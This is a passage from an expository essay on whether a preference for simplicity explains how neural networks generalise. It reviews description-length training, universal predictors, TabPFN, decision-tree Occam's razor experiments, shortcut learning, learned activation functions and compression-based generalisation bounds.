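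### When training misses the short solution

Formal languages are a cleaner test than ARC, because we know the exact rule. One such language contains every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network has to count to predict exactly when a string will end, and one that has learned the rule can do this even for strings much longer than any in training.

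In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Geyer and colleagues trained recurrent networks to minimise description length. These networks read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. The description includes the whole network, so every unit, connection and weight adds to its length. The researchers wrote weights as fractions, and simpler fractions take fewer bits. The networks learned the language above, several harder ones and binary addition. They were so small that the researchers could prove many of them correct for inputs of any length.

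In later work on a benchmark for such languages, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) found that networks trained by description length generalised better than conventionally trained ones, and from fewer examples, as the simplicity view predicts. Gradient descent can't optimise this objective, because adding a unit or changing a fraction is a discrete step. The researchers instead used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters a population of networks and keeps the better ones. The search also set the networks' wiring and could use several types of unit, so the objective wasn't the only difference from conventional training.

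In 2024, the same three researchers isolated the effect of the objective by keeping the architecture fixed. They built by hand an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, that handles the a's and b's perfectly, and checked whether it was an optimum of the usual training objectives. It wasn't, even with common penalties on the size of the weights, so training could move away from the correct solution after reaching it. The correct network was an optimum when the objective was description length. The usual penalties evidently don't measure the kind of simplicity that matters here.

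Any way of encoding a network's weights captures some regularities and misses others, so an objective based on it may not reward every pattern in the data. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that some encodings for transformers avoid this problem in the limit. As the transformer gets more layers and a longer input, the shortest total description of any dataset becomes at most a constant longer than the best one that any computable scheme of this kind can provide. Even an objective with this property may not be enough if training can't find its minimum.

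The proof builds a transformer that simulates a universal computer. Extra tokens at the start of the input hold the program, and the remaining weights act as an interpreter that runs it. The number of layers limits how many steps the program can take, and the number of tokens limits its memory. We can then assign each setting of the tokens a description length equal to the length of the program it represents. The interpreter is the same for every program, so it adds only a constant to the description length.

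This first objective would be of little use in practice, because it covers only transformers that imitate a step-by-step machine and doesn't account for their ability to do many calculations in parallel. Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a second objective that gradient descent can optimise. It treats each weight as uncertain and encodes the weights using a mixture of bell curves that adapts to them. Weights then take few bits if they cluster around a few values or don't need to be precise. Shaw and colleagues prove that this objective can have the same guarantee.

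The researchers tested the objective on an algorithmic task for which they had constructed a solution by hand. The objective gave this solution a short description, and it generalised well. But standard optimisers failed to find such solutions from random initial weights, so the failure was in the search rather than in how the objective ranked solutions.

A likely reason is that a partly correct algorithm may be no better than a wrong one, which is also what makes parity hard for gradient descent. A penalty on description length can make this worse early in training. Before the weights form a working algorithm, the information in them takes bits without improving the predictions, so the penalty favours removing it. CompressARC's lost tables show a similar effect.

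Shaw and colleagues' guarantee holds only up to a constant, so two objectives that share it can still have different best solutions on a small dataset. They advise choosing a flexible encoding that isn't tied to one machine, but the theorem doesn't determine which encoding to choose.

### Learning the prior from random programs

Another approach puts the preference for simplicity into the training data and leaves the objective unchanged. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generate random programs, run them on a universal machine, and train networks to predict the next symbol of the output. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the training data approximately follow Solomonoff's prior.

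A network that minimises log loss on these data should learn to predict as that prior does. Suppose that 1,000 of the outputs begin with 0101, and that 990 of them continue with 0. The network then minimises its average loss after 0101 by giving 0 a probability of 0.99. With unlimited data, the network would become Solomonoff's predictor if it could represent all the right predictions and the training method found them. This is an instance of meta-learning, in which a network learns from many tasks how to learn a new one. After training, the network adapts to a new sequence by reading it, without changing its weights.

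In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues have to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but the researchers made interesting ones 137 times as common by choosing instructions with unequal probabilities. They prove that the resulting prior is still universal as long as every program has some chance of appearing. As in Sterkenburg's argument, the long-run guarantee still holds after a large change in the weights.

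Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on program outputs could apply what they had learned to other tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler kind of sequence, in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the best possible predictor is known. Large transformers and LSTMs trained on the same data both matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still predicted well but the transformers did not. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes unlimited data, and that with finite data a network's inductive biases are important for strong generalisation.

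Peter Bloem extended the approach to real data in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). Networks pretrained on the outputs of random computations learned real sequences faster and generalised better after further training. This supports the idea that a general prior is useful in many domains, and it fits the view that pretraining absorbs the constant in advance.

The most successful use of synthetic data uses a much narrower prior. In 2022, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a transformer for tables, such as a list of patients with their test results and diagnoses. They trained it on artificial tables. To make each one, they drew a random causal diagram, in which some variables influence others, and gave each link a random function and some noise. They used some of the variables as the table's columns and one as the label to predict. Diagrams with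 few variables and connections were more likely, so the prior favours simple causal explanations.

The transformer learns to predict missing labels across millions of such tables. Given a real table, it reads the labelled rows and predicts the others in a single pass, without training on that table. The first version handled up to about 1,000 labelled rows, and the second, published in *Nature* in January 2025, handled up to 10,000. In 2.8 seconds, the second version outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, from November 2025, extended the range to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, every time when both used default settings.

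TabPFN is good evidence that a preference for simplicity can make a learner very effective on small datasets. But its designers also chose what should count as simple. Their prior consists of causal diagrams with noisy links, which suit tables of measurements, and it doesn't especially favour a short program that generates the digits of π. The transformer's design adds further assumptions, for example that row order doesn't matter. Compared with the networks trained on random programs, TabPFN trades generality for a prior in which useful rules for tables are already common.

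## When does a preference for simple functions mislead?

A preference for simple functions misleads a learner when a rule simpler than the right one also fits the training data, or nearly fits it. The right rule may be complicated, or it may be one that a short program could compute but the learner can only represent in a long form. Researchers documented such failures in small decision trees in the 1990s and have since found them in neural networks.

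### Building every tree that fits

Designers of decision-tree programs often cite Occam's razor to justify favouring small trees. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) tested this preference by building every tree that fits a training set. Their main target was a rule over five yes-or-no features, which allow 32 cases. The answer is yes if X, Y and Z all hold, or if A and B both hold. In each of 100 trials, they drew 20 cases at random, built all the trees that classified those 20 correctly, and tested the trees on the other 12.

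The smallest tree that expresses this rule has eight questions. Trees with only four questions often fitted the training data, but they were less accurate on average than trees with five. Trees with seven questions also did better than trees with six. The average error then rose with size from seven questions to 16. The pattern stayed the same when Murphy and Pazzani discarded unbalanced training sets. For simpler targets, such as "A and B both hold", the smallest trees were the most accurate.

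A general preference for larger trees would have done worse. On average, 377 trees with eight questions fitted the training data, and about 18 (5%) were fully correct. With 13 questions, about 5,069 trees fitted and 67 (1.3%) were fully correct. In a further 1,000 trials, the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more often the more accurate.

Even knowing the size of the correct tree wouldn't have been a reliable guide to which tree to choose. When the smallest tree that fitted the data had six questions, a random eight-question tree was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate 23% of the time. But when the smallest had five, it was more likely to be more accurate than a random tree of any larger size than less accurate. Murphy and Pazzani still advise preferring simple rules when nothing else is known. They think that learning a complex rule reliably takes a bias towards particular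 complex rules, because there are too many to favour them all.

### Larger trees with the same fit

*Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (Webb, 1996) described a systematic way to make decision trees larger and more accurate without changing how they classify the training data. The decision-tree program C4.5 stops dividing up the cases once its tree accounts for the training examples, so some of the resulting categories cover large regions that contain no examples. Webb's extension, C4.5X, finds these regions and checks whether other examples support a different label for them.

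In Webb's illustration, C4.5 labels every case with A ≤ 5 as positive, because all three training examples there are positive. All five examples with B > 5 are negative, and none of them has A ≤ 5. How should the program label a new case with A ≤ 5 and B > 5? C4.5X scores each label by

(P + 1) / (T + 2),

where T is the number of relevant examples and P is how many of them have that label. "Positive" scores 4/5, or 0.80, and "negative" scores 6/7, or 0.86. C4.5X therefore adds a branch that labels the region negative.

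Webb compared the two programs on 13 datasets, with 100 random splits of each, using both full trees and trees that C4.5 had pruned. C4.5X was significantly more accurate in 15 of the 26 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two, both on the same thyroid dataset. Its gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, but its trees typically had about 50% more nodes. C4.5X adds a branch only where examples support it, so these results don't support complexity for its own sake.

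### Is tree size the right measure?

Counting nodes measures how a rule is written, which may have little to do with its meaning. Webb notes that "aged 20 to 40" and "aged 20 to 30 or 30 to 40" are the same rule at two lengths. *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction* (Needham and Dowe, 2001) responds to the tree experiments by measuring simplicity as message length, a close relative of description length, and reports that the evidence then favours the razor. *Occam's Razor and a Non-Syntactic Measure of Decision Tree Complexity* (Paul, 2004) uses a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, by which C4.5X's trees are on average simpler than C4.5's.

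These replies are right that node count is a crude measure of simplicity. But they came after the results they explain, and if we can choose the measure once we know which tree did better, no result can count against Occam's razor. The choice of reference language raises the same problem.

Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled trees that fit the training data in many real-world domains and found that smaller trees were likely to be more accurate. The correlation was statistically significant in most domains. This is compatible with Webb's result because a randomly chosen larger tree is probably less accurate, while C4.5X uses evidence that C4.5 ignores to choose particular larger trees.

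Pedro Domingos reviewed the debate in 1999 and separated two claims that are both called "Occam's razor". Domingos accepted the first, that simple models are desirable in themselves, chiefly because people can understand them. The second is that, of two models with the same training error, the simpler one will probably do better on new cases. Domingos judged this false as a universal principle and unreliable in practice, and proposed constraining learners with knowledge of the subject instead.

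A later talk, Domingos's *Beyond Occam's Razor* (2000), argues that a rule's expected error depends on how the learner found it. A random rule fits ten yes-or-no labels with probability 1 in 1,024. If a learner tries a single rule and it fits, luck is an unlikely explanation. If the learner tries 1,000 unrelated rules, there is a 62% chance that at least one fits by luck. The successful rule may be equally short in both cases. Domingos reports that taking the search into account significantly improved a rule learner's accuracy.

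### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning means relying on an easy feature that predicts the training labels while ignoring a harder one that would also work outside the training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour gets almost every picture right, but it mistakes a polar bear for a swan. Using shape would nearly always give the right answer but requires a more complicated rule.

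To study this, they built datasets in which they could rank features by simplicity. In one, each example consists of 50 numbers. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates them. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to classify every example correctly.

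To test which numbers a trained network used, Shah and colleagues then replaced a number's value in each example with its value from another random example, which breaks the number's link to the label. They measured performance with AUC, which is 1.0 when the network separates the classes perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. Scrambling the first number lowered the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the other 49 left it at 1.0, so the network had learned to use only the first number.

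The same thing happened when the simplest feature had five bands and the others had seven, so networks can learn five bands when nothing easier is available. It also happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, where the networks used only the digits even though zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks.

These training sets contain no evidence that the simple rule is a mistake. The rule can fail when the feature no longer predicts the label, or when someone alters the feature slightly. In the dataset of 50 numbers, changing the first from 0.1 to −0.1 can reverse the answer, even if the other 49 all still indicate the original one.

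In another version, Shah and colleagues made the first number uninformative for 10% of the examples. A rule that uses only this number can be right at most 95% of the time, while a rule that uses any one of the banded features can still reach 100%. The networks relied on the first number anyway, so their preference for simplicity lowered accuracy even on new examples from the same source. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples, solved the problem. These datasets are extreme by design, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same mechanism explains failures on real data.

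### When more data changes the rule

If networks trade simplicity against fit, the amount of data should affect which feature they learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive this from description length. With N labelled examples, they score each candidate rule by

bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per label.

The excess is the average number of bits lost by using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. Describing the rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the total lost to its inaccuracy grows with the amount of data.

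One example is telling water birds from land birds in photographs. A learner can use the background, which is easy but unreliable, or the bird's body, which is harder but works everywhere. It can also combine all available cues, including details that reveal where each photograph was taken. Combining them all fits the training locations best but may fail in new ones. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

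| Rule | Bits to describe | Excess bits per label | Total, 500 photographs | Total, 10,000 photographs | Total, 100,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50 | 0.30 | 200 | 3,050 | 30,050 |
| Bird's body | 500 | 0.05 | 525 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| All cues | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The body rule takes 450 more bits to describe than the background rule but saves 0.25 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description after 450 / 0.25 = 1,800 photographs. Using all the cues takes another 2,500 bits and saves a further 0.05 bits per label, so it gives the shortest total after 50,000 photographs. Between these two points, the learner uses the body rule, which works in new places. Beyond 50,000, it uses all the cues, and more data from the same locations improves accuracy there but can reduce it elsewhere.

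Changes to the data or the learner move these points. If more of the photographs showed water birds on land, the background rule might waste 0.55 bits per label, and the learner would switch to the body rule after 900 photographs. If background and body predicted the labels equally well, the learner would never switch. Pretraining could make the switch come earlier, because a network that already recognises bodies needs fewer extra bits. If it needed only 150 bits for the body rule, it would switch after 400 photographs.

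Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. Small watermarks, which came from a different set for each simulated environment, were a complex cue. The researchers trained networks on datasets of various sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, the networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

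The prediction depends on how description length is measured. Marty and colleagues train a network on growing amounts of data that contain only one useful feature. At each stage, they measure how much worse it predicts the next labels than the fully trained network does, and the sum of these differences is the description length. A rule is therefore simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so the measure reflects the network's own inductive bias. The agreement between prediction and outcome is also less surprising because both come from training networks. The experiment is good evidence for a trade-off between ease of learning and accuracy, but not for a preference that all learners share.

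Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset is harder to explain this way. The first number leaves one bit undetermined for 10% of examples, an average of 0.1 bits per label. If a banded rule took 100 bits more to describe, it would save that many bits after 1,000 examples, so with enough data an ideal learner would switch to it, but the networks didn't. One possible reason is that once an easy feature accounts for most of the labels, too few errors remain to push the weights towards a harder one.

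Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can protect a network from complex but unreliable cues. This would be difficult to apply, because an engineer would have to know which cues are unreliable to choose the right amount of data. An engineer who knew this could often remove those cues directly.

### Activation functions fitted to the task

The ReLU activation is a major source of networks' simplicity bias, but that bias may not help on every task. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate activation function for each dataset. The function is defined by about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it can take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. Each round starts from new random weights and a new split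 of the data, so the function can't be fitted to just one training run.

One measure of a network's complexity adds up the sizes of the changes in its output over small steps along a straight line from one training example to another. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again scores 3.

On four standard image datasets, the learned functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth version very similar to GeLU, which is already widely used. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like functions that performed about as well.

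The results changed when Teney and colleagues kept the same images but had the network output the category's number directly, so that an output of 6.8 counts as a 7. ReLU networks became much less accurate, and learned activation functions clearly helped. More complex networks were also more accurate on this task, unlike in ordinary classification.

Results on tabular data were similar. Across 16 datasets, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Giving each column its own learned function worked best and sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and plain ReLU networks did quite well on some.

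Some improvement is unsurprising because the method tunes the activation function to each task. But the same tuning gained almost nothing on image classification, so image classification is a useful control. On one image dataset, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. The learned functions therefore provided some other useful bias that the complexity score doesn't capture.

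### A complex rule, or the wrong language?

Teney and colleagues conclude that these tasks call for more complex functions. That is true by their measure, but a short program can still compute a function whose output changes often. Suppose a shop is busy every seventh day, and a network must predict the busy days from the day's number, 1 to 365. A program only needs to check whether the number is divisible by 7. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs about 100 units, because its output has to rise and fall 52 times and each unit adds only one bend. With a sine activation, one unit is enough, because its wave can peak every seven days.

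The image experiment fits this diagnosis well. Turning a category into its number takes almost no extra code, so the right rule has nearly the same program length in both versions of the task. But the rule is harder for a ReLU network to express when the output is a number, because two digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7, then need outputs that are far apart.

Grokking is probably another example of a preference for simple functions misleading. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training, typically on tasks such as addition modulo a fixed number. A very short program can do modular addition, but the output jumps when it wraps around, as when 18 + 1 gives 0 modulo 19. Teney and colleagues found activation functions that removed the delay in generalisation.

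Even Murphy and Pazzani's target is simpler as a formula than as a decision tree. The formula mentions each of the five features once. A tree that tests A first needs eight tests, because it has to include those for X, Y and Z twice, once for cases where A fails and once for cases where A holds but B doesn't.

A preference for simple functions can mislead when a shortcut fits the training data as well as the right rule does, because the shortcut is usually simpler. For example, checking whether the background is blue takes less code than recognising a bird in almost any language not designed for the task. Changing the activation function may steer the network towards another feature, as Teney and colleagues found, but the training data can't establish which feature will hold elsewhere. Identifying the right feature requires prior knowledge that favours it or data in which the two features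 predict different labels, such as pictures of polar bears against blue backgrounds.

When the language is the problem, a better encoding can replace a lot of data. In the shop example, an engineer could add a column for the day of the week, and a few weeks of records would then be enough. If the busy days followed no pattern, only a column listing them would help.

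## Does simplicity explain generalisation, or only describe it?

Simplicity explains part of why neural networks generalise. If a trained network has a short enough description in a language fixed before anyone saw the data, we can prove that it will probably do almost as well on new cases as it did in training. But no theorem guarantees that networks trained on real data will have short descriptions. They do when the data contain patterns that suit the network, and that also needs explaining.

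### Networks that can fit anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks still learned the meaningless labels, and training took at most a few times longer. The researchers also trained networks on the true labels with and without three common aids to generalisation: data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

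| Network | Labels | Aids in use | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | True | Augmentation, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 10.48% |
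| Convolutional, ImageNet | True | All three | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | True | Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Convolutional, ImageNet | Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Removing all the aids lowered accuracy by three points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, so they help but can't be the main reason that networks generalise. Architecture mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where the convolutional network scored 33 points higher than the fully connected one with no aids on either. On ImageNet, augmentation alone removed a third of the errors.

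The random labels are a problem for classical learning theory, which explains generalisation by the limited capacity of a class of rules. Capacity is roughly the class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. For a class of N rules, the limit on the true error is the Occam bound with ln N in place of K ln 2, so it loosens as the class grows. A class that can fit any labels is too large for this kind of bound to be useful.

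Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 100,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in their convolutional network. The proof arranges the examples along a line and gives each one a unit that outputs zero for all earlier examples, so each unit in turn can correct the output for its own example without changing the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

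### Description length as the missing measure

Both Wilson and Goldblum et al. propose description length as that measure. They start from the fact that a good classifier can compress its training labels. As in the earlier calculation for CIFAR-10, the total compressed length is the classifier's log loss on the labels plus the length of its description. The description takes K bits, plus about 2 log₂ K bits to mark where it ends.

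Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 can be stored in 50,000 bits and has an average loss of one bit per label. Encoding the labels with it takes about 100,000 bits, including the classifier itself, instead of 166,096. Random labels would compress this far with a probability of roughly 2⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰, so we can rule out that the real labels are random. Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the labels of CIFAR-100 and of most of the tables they tested. The inputs have structure too. An ordinary file compressor reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled the data.

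For random labels, they prove a limit in the other direction. If there are n labels in C categories, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

average log loss ≥ log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + constant) / n.

Random labels are almost certainly incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than possible labellings. A small classifier that predicted them well would compress them, so such a classifier almost certainly doesn't exist.

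If CIFAR-10's 50,000 images have random labels, a 5,000-bit classifier can't reduce its loss below about 3.22 bits per label, compared with 3.32 for blind guessing. The limit disappears at around 166,000 bits, which is enough to store all the labels. Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network had about 53 million bits of weights, so its success in fitting random labels doesn't contradict the theorem.

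Goldblum and colleagues present a no-free-lunch theorem about complexity. It concerns how well a classifier fits the labels it is given, so it doesn't prove that a learner will succeed when labels are compressible. To show that, they need the Occam bound, which limits the true error of a classifier that fits the data and has a short description.

Wilson adds that the random-label result isn't unique to neural networks. A 150th-order polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers fits a sensible curve to structured data but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that puts a prior directly on functions, reproduces the results for CIFAR-10 with partly random labels. Both models can represent almost any function but become complex only when the data require it. Wilson thinks the same soft preference for simplicity makes networks generalise.

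Language models seem to have very little preference for simplicity before they see data. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of 100 symbols and measured their average complexity. It was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, 98.00 for an untrained GPT-2, and 60.81 for the same model after training on text. The difference between the untrained model and random sequences is statistically clear but tiny, so most of the trained model's preference came from its data.

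### Limits on the error of real networks

For years, error bounds for large networks were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error rate as bad as guessing. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds at a practical scale by compressing trained networks. They bounded the ImageNet error rate at 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing, and described their bounds as "far from tight".

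Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They fixed a network's random starting weights and a random table that converts a short list of numbers into changes to all the weights. Training could adjust only the list, and they then rounded each entry to one of a few values. Their best network for handwritten digits took about 3,000 bits to describe. With 60,000 examples, the Occam bound adds about 13 percentage points to the training error of such a network. They used a related but tighter bound.

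| Dataset | Error from guessing | Limit, prior fixed in advance | Limit, after pretraining on other images | Limit, prior trained on part of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the figures in the last column don't explain generalisation, though they look the most impressive and Wilson quotes one of them, 16.6%, to illustrate how tight these bounds can be. Lotfi and colleagues get these figures by training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and using the remaining data to bound the effect of any further changes. If the network hardly changes after that, the method amounts to testing it on held-back examples. Testing on 10,000 such examples is enough to show with 95%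 confidence that a network's true error exceeds its measured error by at most 1.2 points, but it doesn't explain why the error is low. The figure relevant to explaining generalisation is 58.2%, which is much better than guessing but well short of what real networks achieve.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for language models as well, and these become stronger as models and their training data grow together. The researchers stored each weight at low precision, but a larger model still takes more space even if it has learned nothing more.

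Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by recording what a model learns during training. A "student" model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, and a "teacher" model trained on real text picks one. The record contains only the chosen candidate's number, which takes few bits when the two models make similar predictions. Anyone with the record, the seed and the training procedure can rebuild the student exactly.

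This takes about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 0.05 bits per training token. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions, so the number of weights is a poor measure of complexity. The method also predicts overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description soon grew faster than its training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass. These guarantees apply to the student, which only approximates the teacher.

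### Simple classes and simple models

Classical theorems link a model's accuracy to the size of the class it is chosen from, while newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no comparable theorem connects individual simplicity to accuracy, so the newer accounts invoke simplicity where the classical ones had a theorem.

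A small class can consist entirely of complex models. Suppose we fix 1,000 rules in advance, each a huge table of random labels. By the classical bound, with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, no rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than about seven percentage points. The rules would probably all do badly, but we would see this in their training errors. Conversely, a class can have unlimited capacity even if each rule in it is simple by parameter count. Consider rules that answer "yes" when sin(αx) is positive. Their only adjustable number is α, but if we choose it precisely enough, we can produce any pattern of answers on suitably placed points.

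How simple a solution is depends on the language or measure used, and some popular measures don't track accuracy. One such measure is the norm of a model's weights, where a smaller norm counts as simpler. Zhang and colleagues fitted a training set of handwritten digits exactly, using the smallest weight norm that could do so. When they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

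Sterkenburg and colleagues don't claim that classical theory alone explains accuracy. The theory limits the gap between training error and true error, but engineers still have to choose a class that contains a good rule. That limit holds whether or not the world is simple, whereas the new explanation has to assume that simpler models are better, even among those that all fit the data.

### What the compression bounds assume

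The compression bounds are the obvious counterexample, because they apply to individual models and include a penalty for description length. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the strength of these bounds depends on the prior. The bounds hold for any prior fixed in advance, but are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under that prior.

This reply is largely correct. Fewer than 2ᴷ⁺¹ rules can have descriptions of at most K bits, so the Occam bound for a K-bit rule is close to the classical bound for a class of that size. A list of the same number of complicated rules, chosen before seeing the data, would give the same guarantee. Still, the Occam bound proves that a particular trained network will probably generalise, given its training error and its length in a fixed code. No one has proved that training on real problems will produce such a network.

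Lotfi and colleagues' own experiments show how much this depends on the data. They compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 weights each:

- **Original photographs.** The convolutional network compressed better and had the lower error limit.
- **Shuffled pixels.** The convolutional network compressed much less well, and its limit was worse than the fully connected network's.
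- **Shuffled labels.** Neither network could both fit the data and compress well, so the limit was 100% for both.

The second case matters most for the dispute over architecture. A fairly short program can undo the shuffle, so the right rule remains about as simple in Kolmogorov's sense. It becomes much more complicated only in the code that Lotfi and colleagues used, which describes changes to a convolutional network's weights. Wilson acknowledges this dependence. His bound uses the length of a classifier's description given the architecture, so the architecture itself adds nothing to that length. His account therefore explains why a convolutional network generalises on photographs by assuming that the architecture already suits them.

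Newer bounds assume more than earlier ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures only the changes made to a pretrained language model, much as Ebtekar and colleagues count only what a learner can't already look up. The update may then be very short, but the bound does not explain the model's pretraining.

Another limitation is that description length doesn't explain how a network can memorise many random labels and still learn the real pattern, though it correctly predicts that the noise does harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced varying fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The networks fitted all the labels every time, and their error on new images rose steadily, reaching 90%, the rate expected from guessing, only when all the labels were random. When half are random, describing the labels takes at least 121,000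 bits, even for someone who knows the correct ones, so any network that fits them all must have a description about that long. The Occam bound then allows an error rate of 92%, which is worse than guessing. A tighter version for rules with no training errors gives 81%.

### Where could the missing assumption come from?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to close the gap, without endorsing any of them.

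The boldest explanation for why simplicity helps learners generalise is that the world is simple. Eddy Keming Chen proposes treating a preference for simple laws of nature as a basic principle of induction, because any account of induction has to start somewhere. But such a general assumption may not explain much. If we cite the success of machine learning as evidence for the assumption, we can't then use the assumption to explain that success. Simple laws of physics also don't imply that a short rule distinguishes cats from dogs. If the simplicity of the world were the whole explanation, architecture should matter only for how easily training finds the simple rule, and augmentation should make little difference to a learner that already prefers simple rules.

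Another possibility is that people create simple patterns in datasets when they decide what to record, which categories to use and how to arrange the results. Image files, for example, store neighbouring points of a scene as neighbouring pixels. Shuffling the pixels preserves the information but removes most of the advantage of convolution, so that advantage depends partly on how pictures are stored. Engineers add patterns deliberately when they use augmentation, for example by including mirrored photographs to give the dataset a symmetry. This account suggests that a network may fail on data collected in a different way. It fits text from the internet less well, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who wrote it weren't constructing a dataset.

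The most modest option is to justify each inductive bias separately in the domain where it works. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that networks succeed on photographs because photographs have very specific statistics, including correlations among many pixels at once and patterns that recur at different scales according to power laws. On this view, architecture and augmentation are central to the explanation because engineers use them to build in assumptions about a domain. We can test those assumptions directly by measuring the statistics of the data or by destroying them, as the shuffling experiments do.

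This approach doesn't offer one explanation for all learning, and it isn't clear that the statistics of photographs count as simplicity. The evidence on architecture supports it better than the other two approaches, but its explanations need not be limited to narrow domains. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same power laws occur outside images. Goldblum and colleagues' convolutional networks also learned from tables with no spatial layout, so at least some of what makes these networks work isn't specific to photographs.
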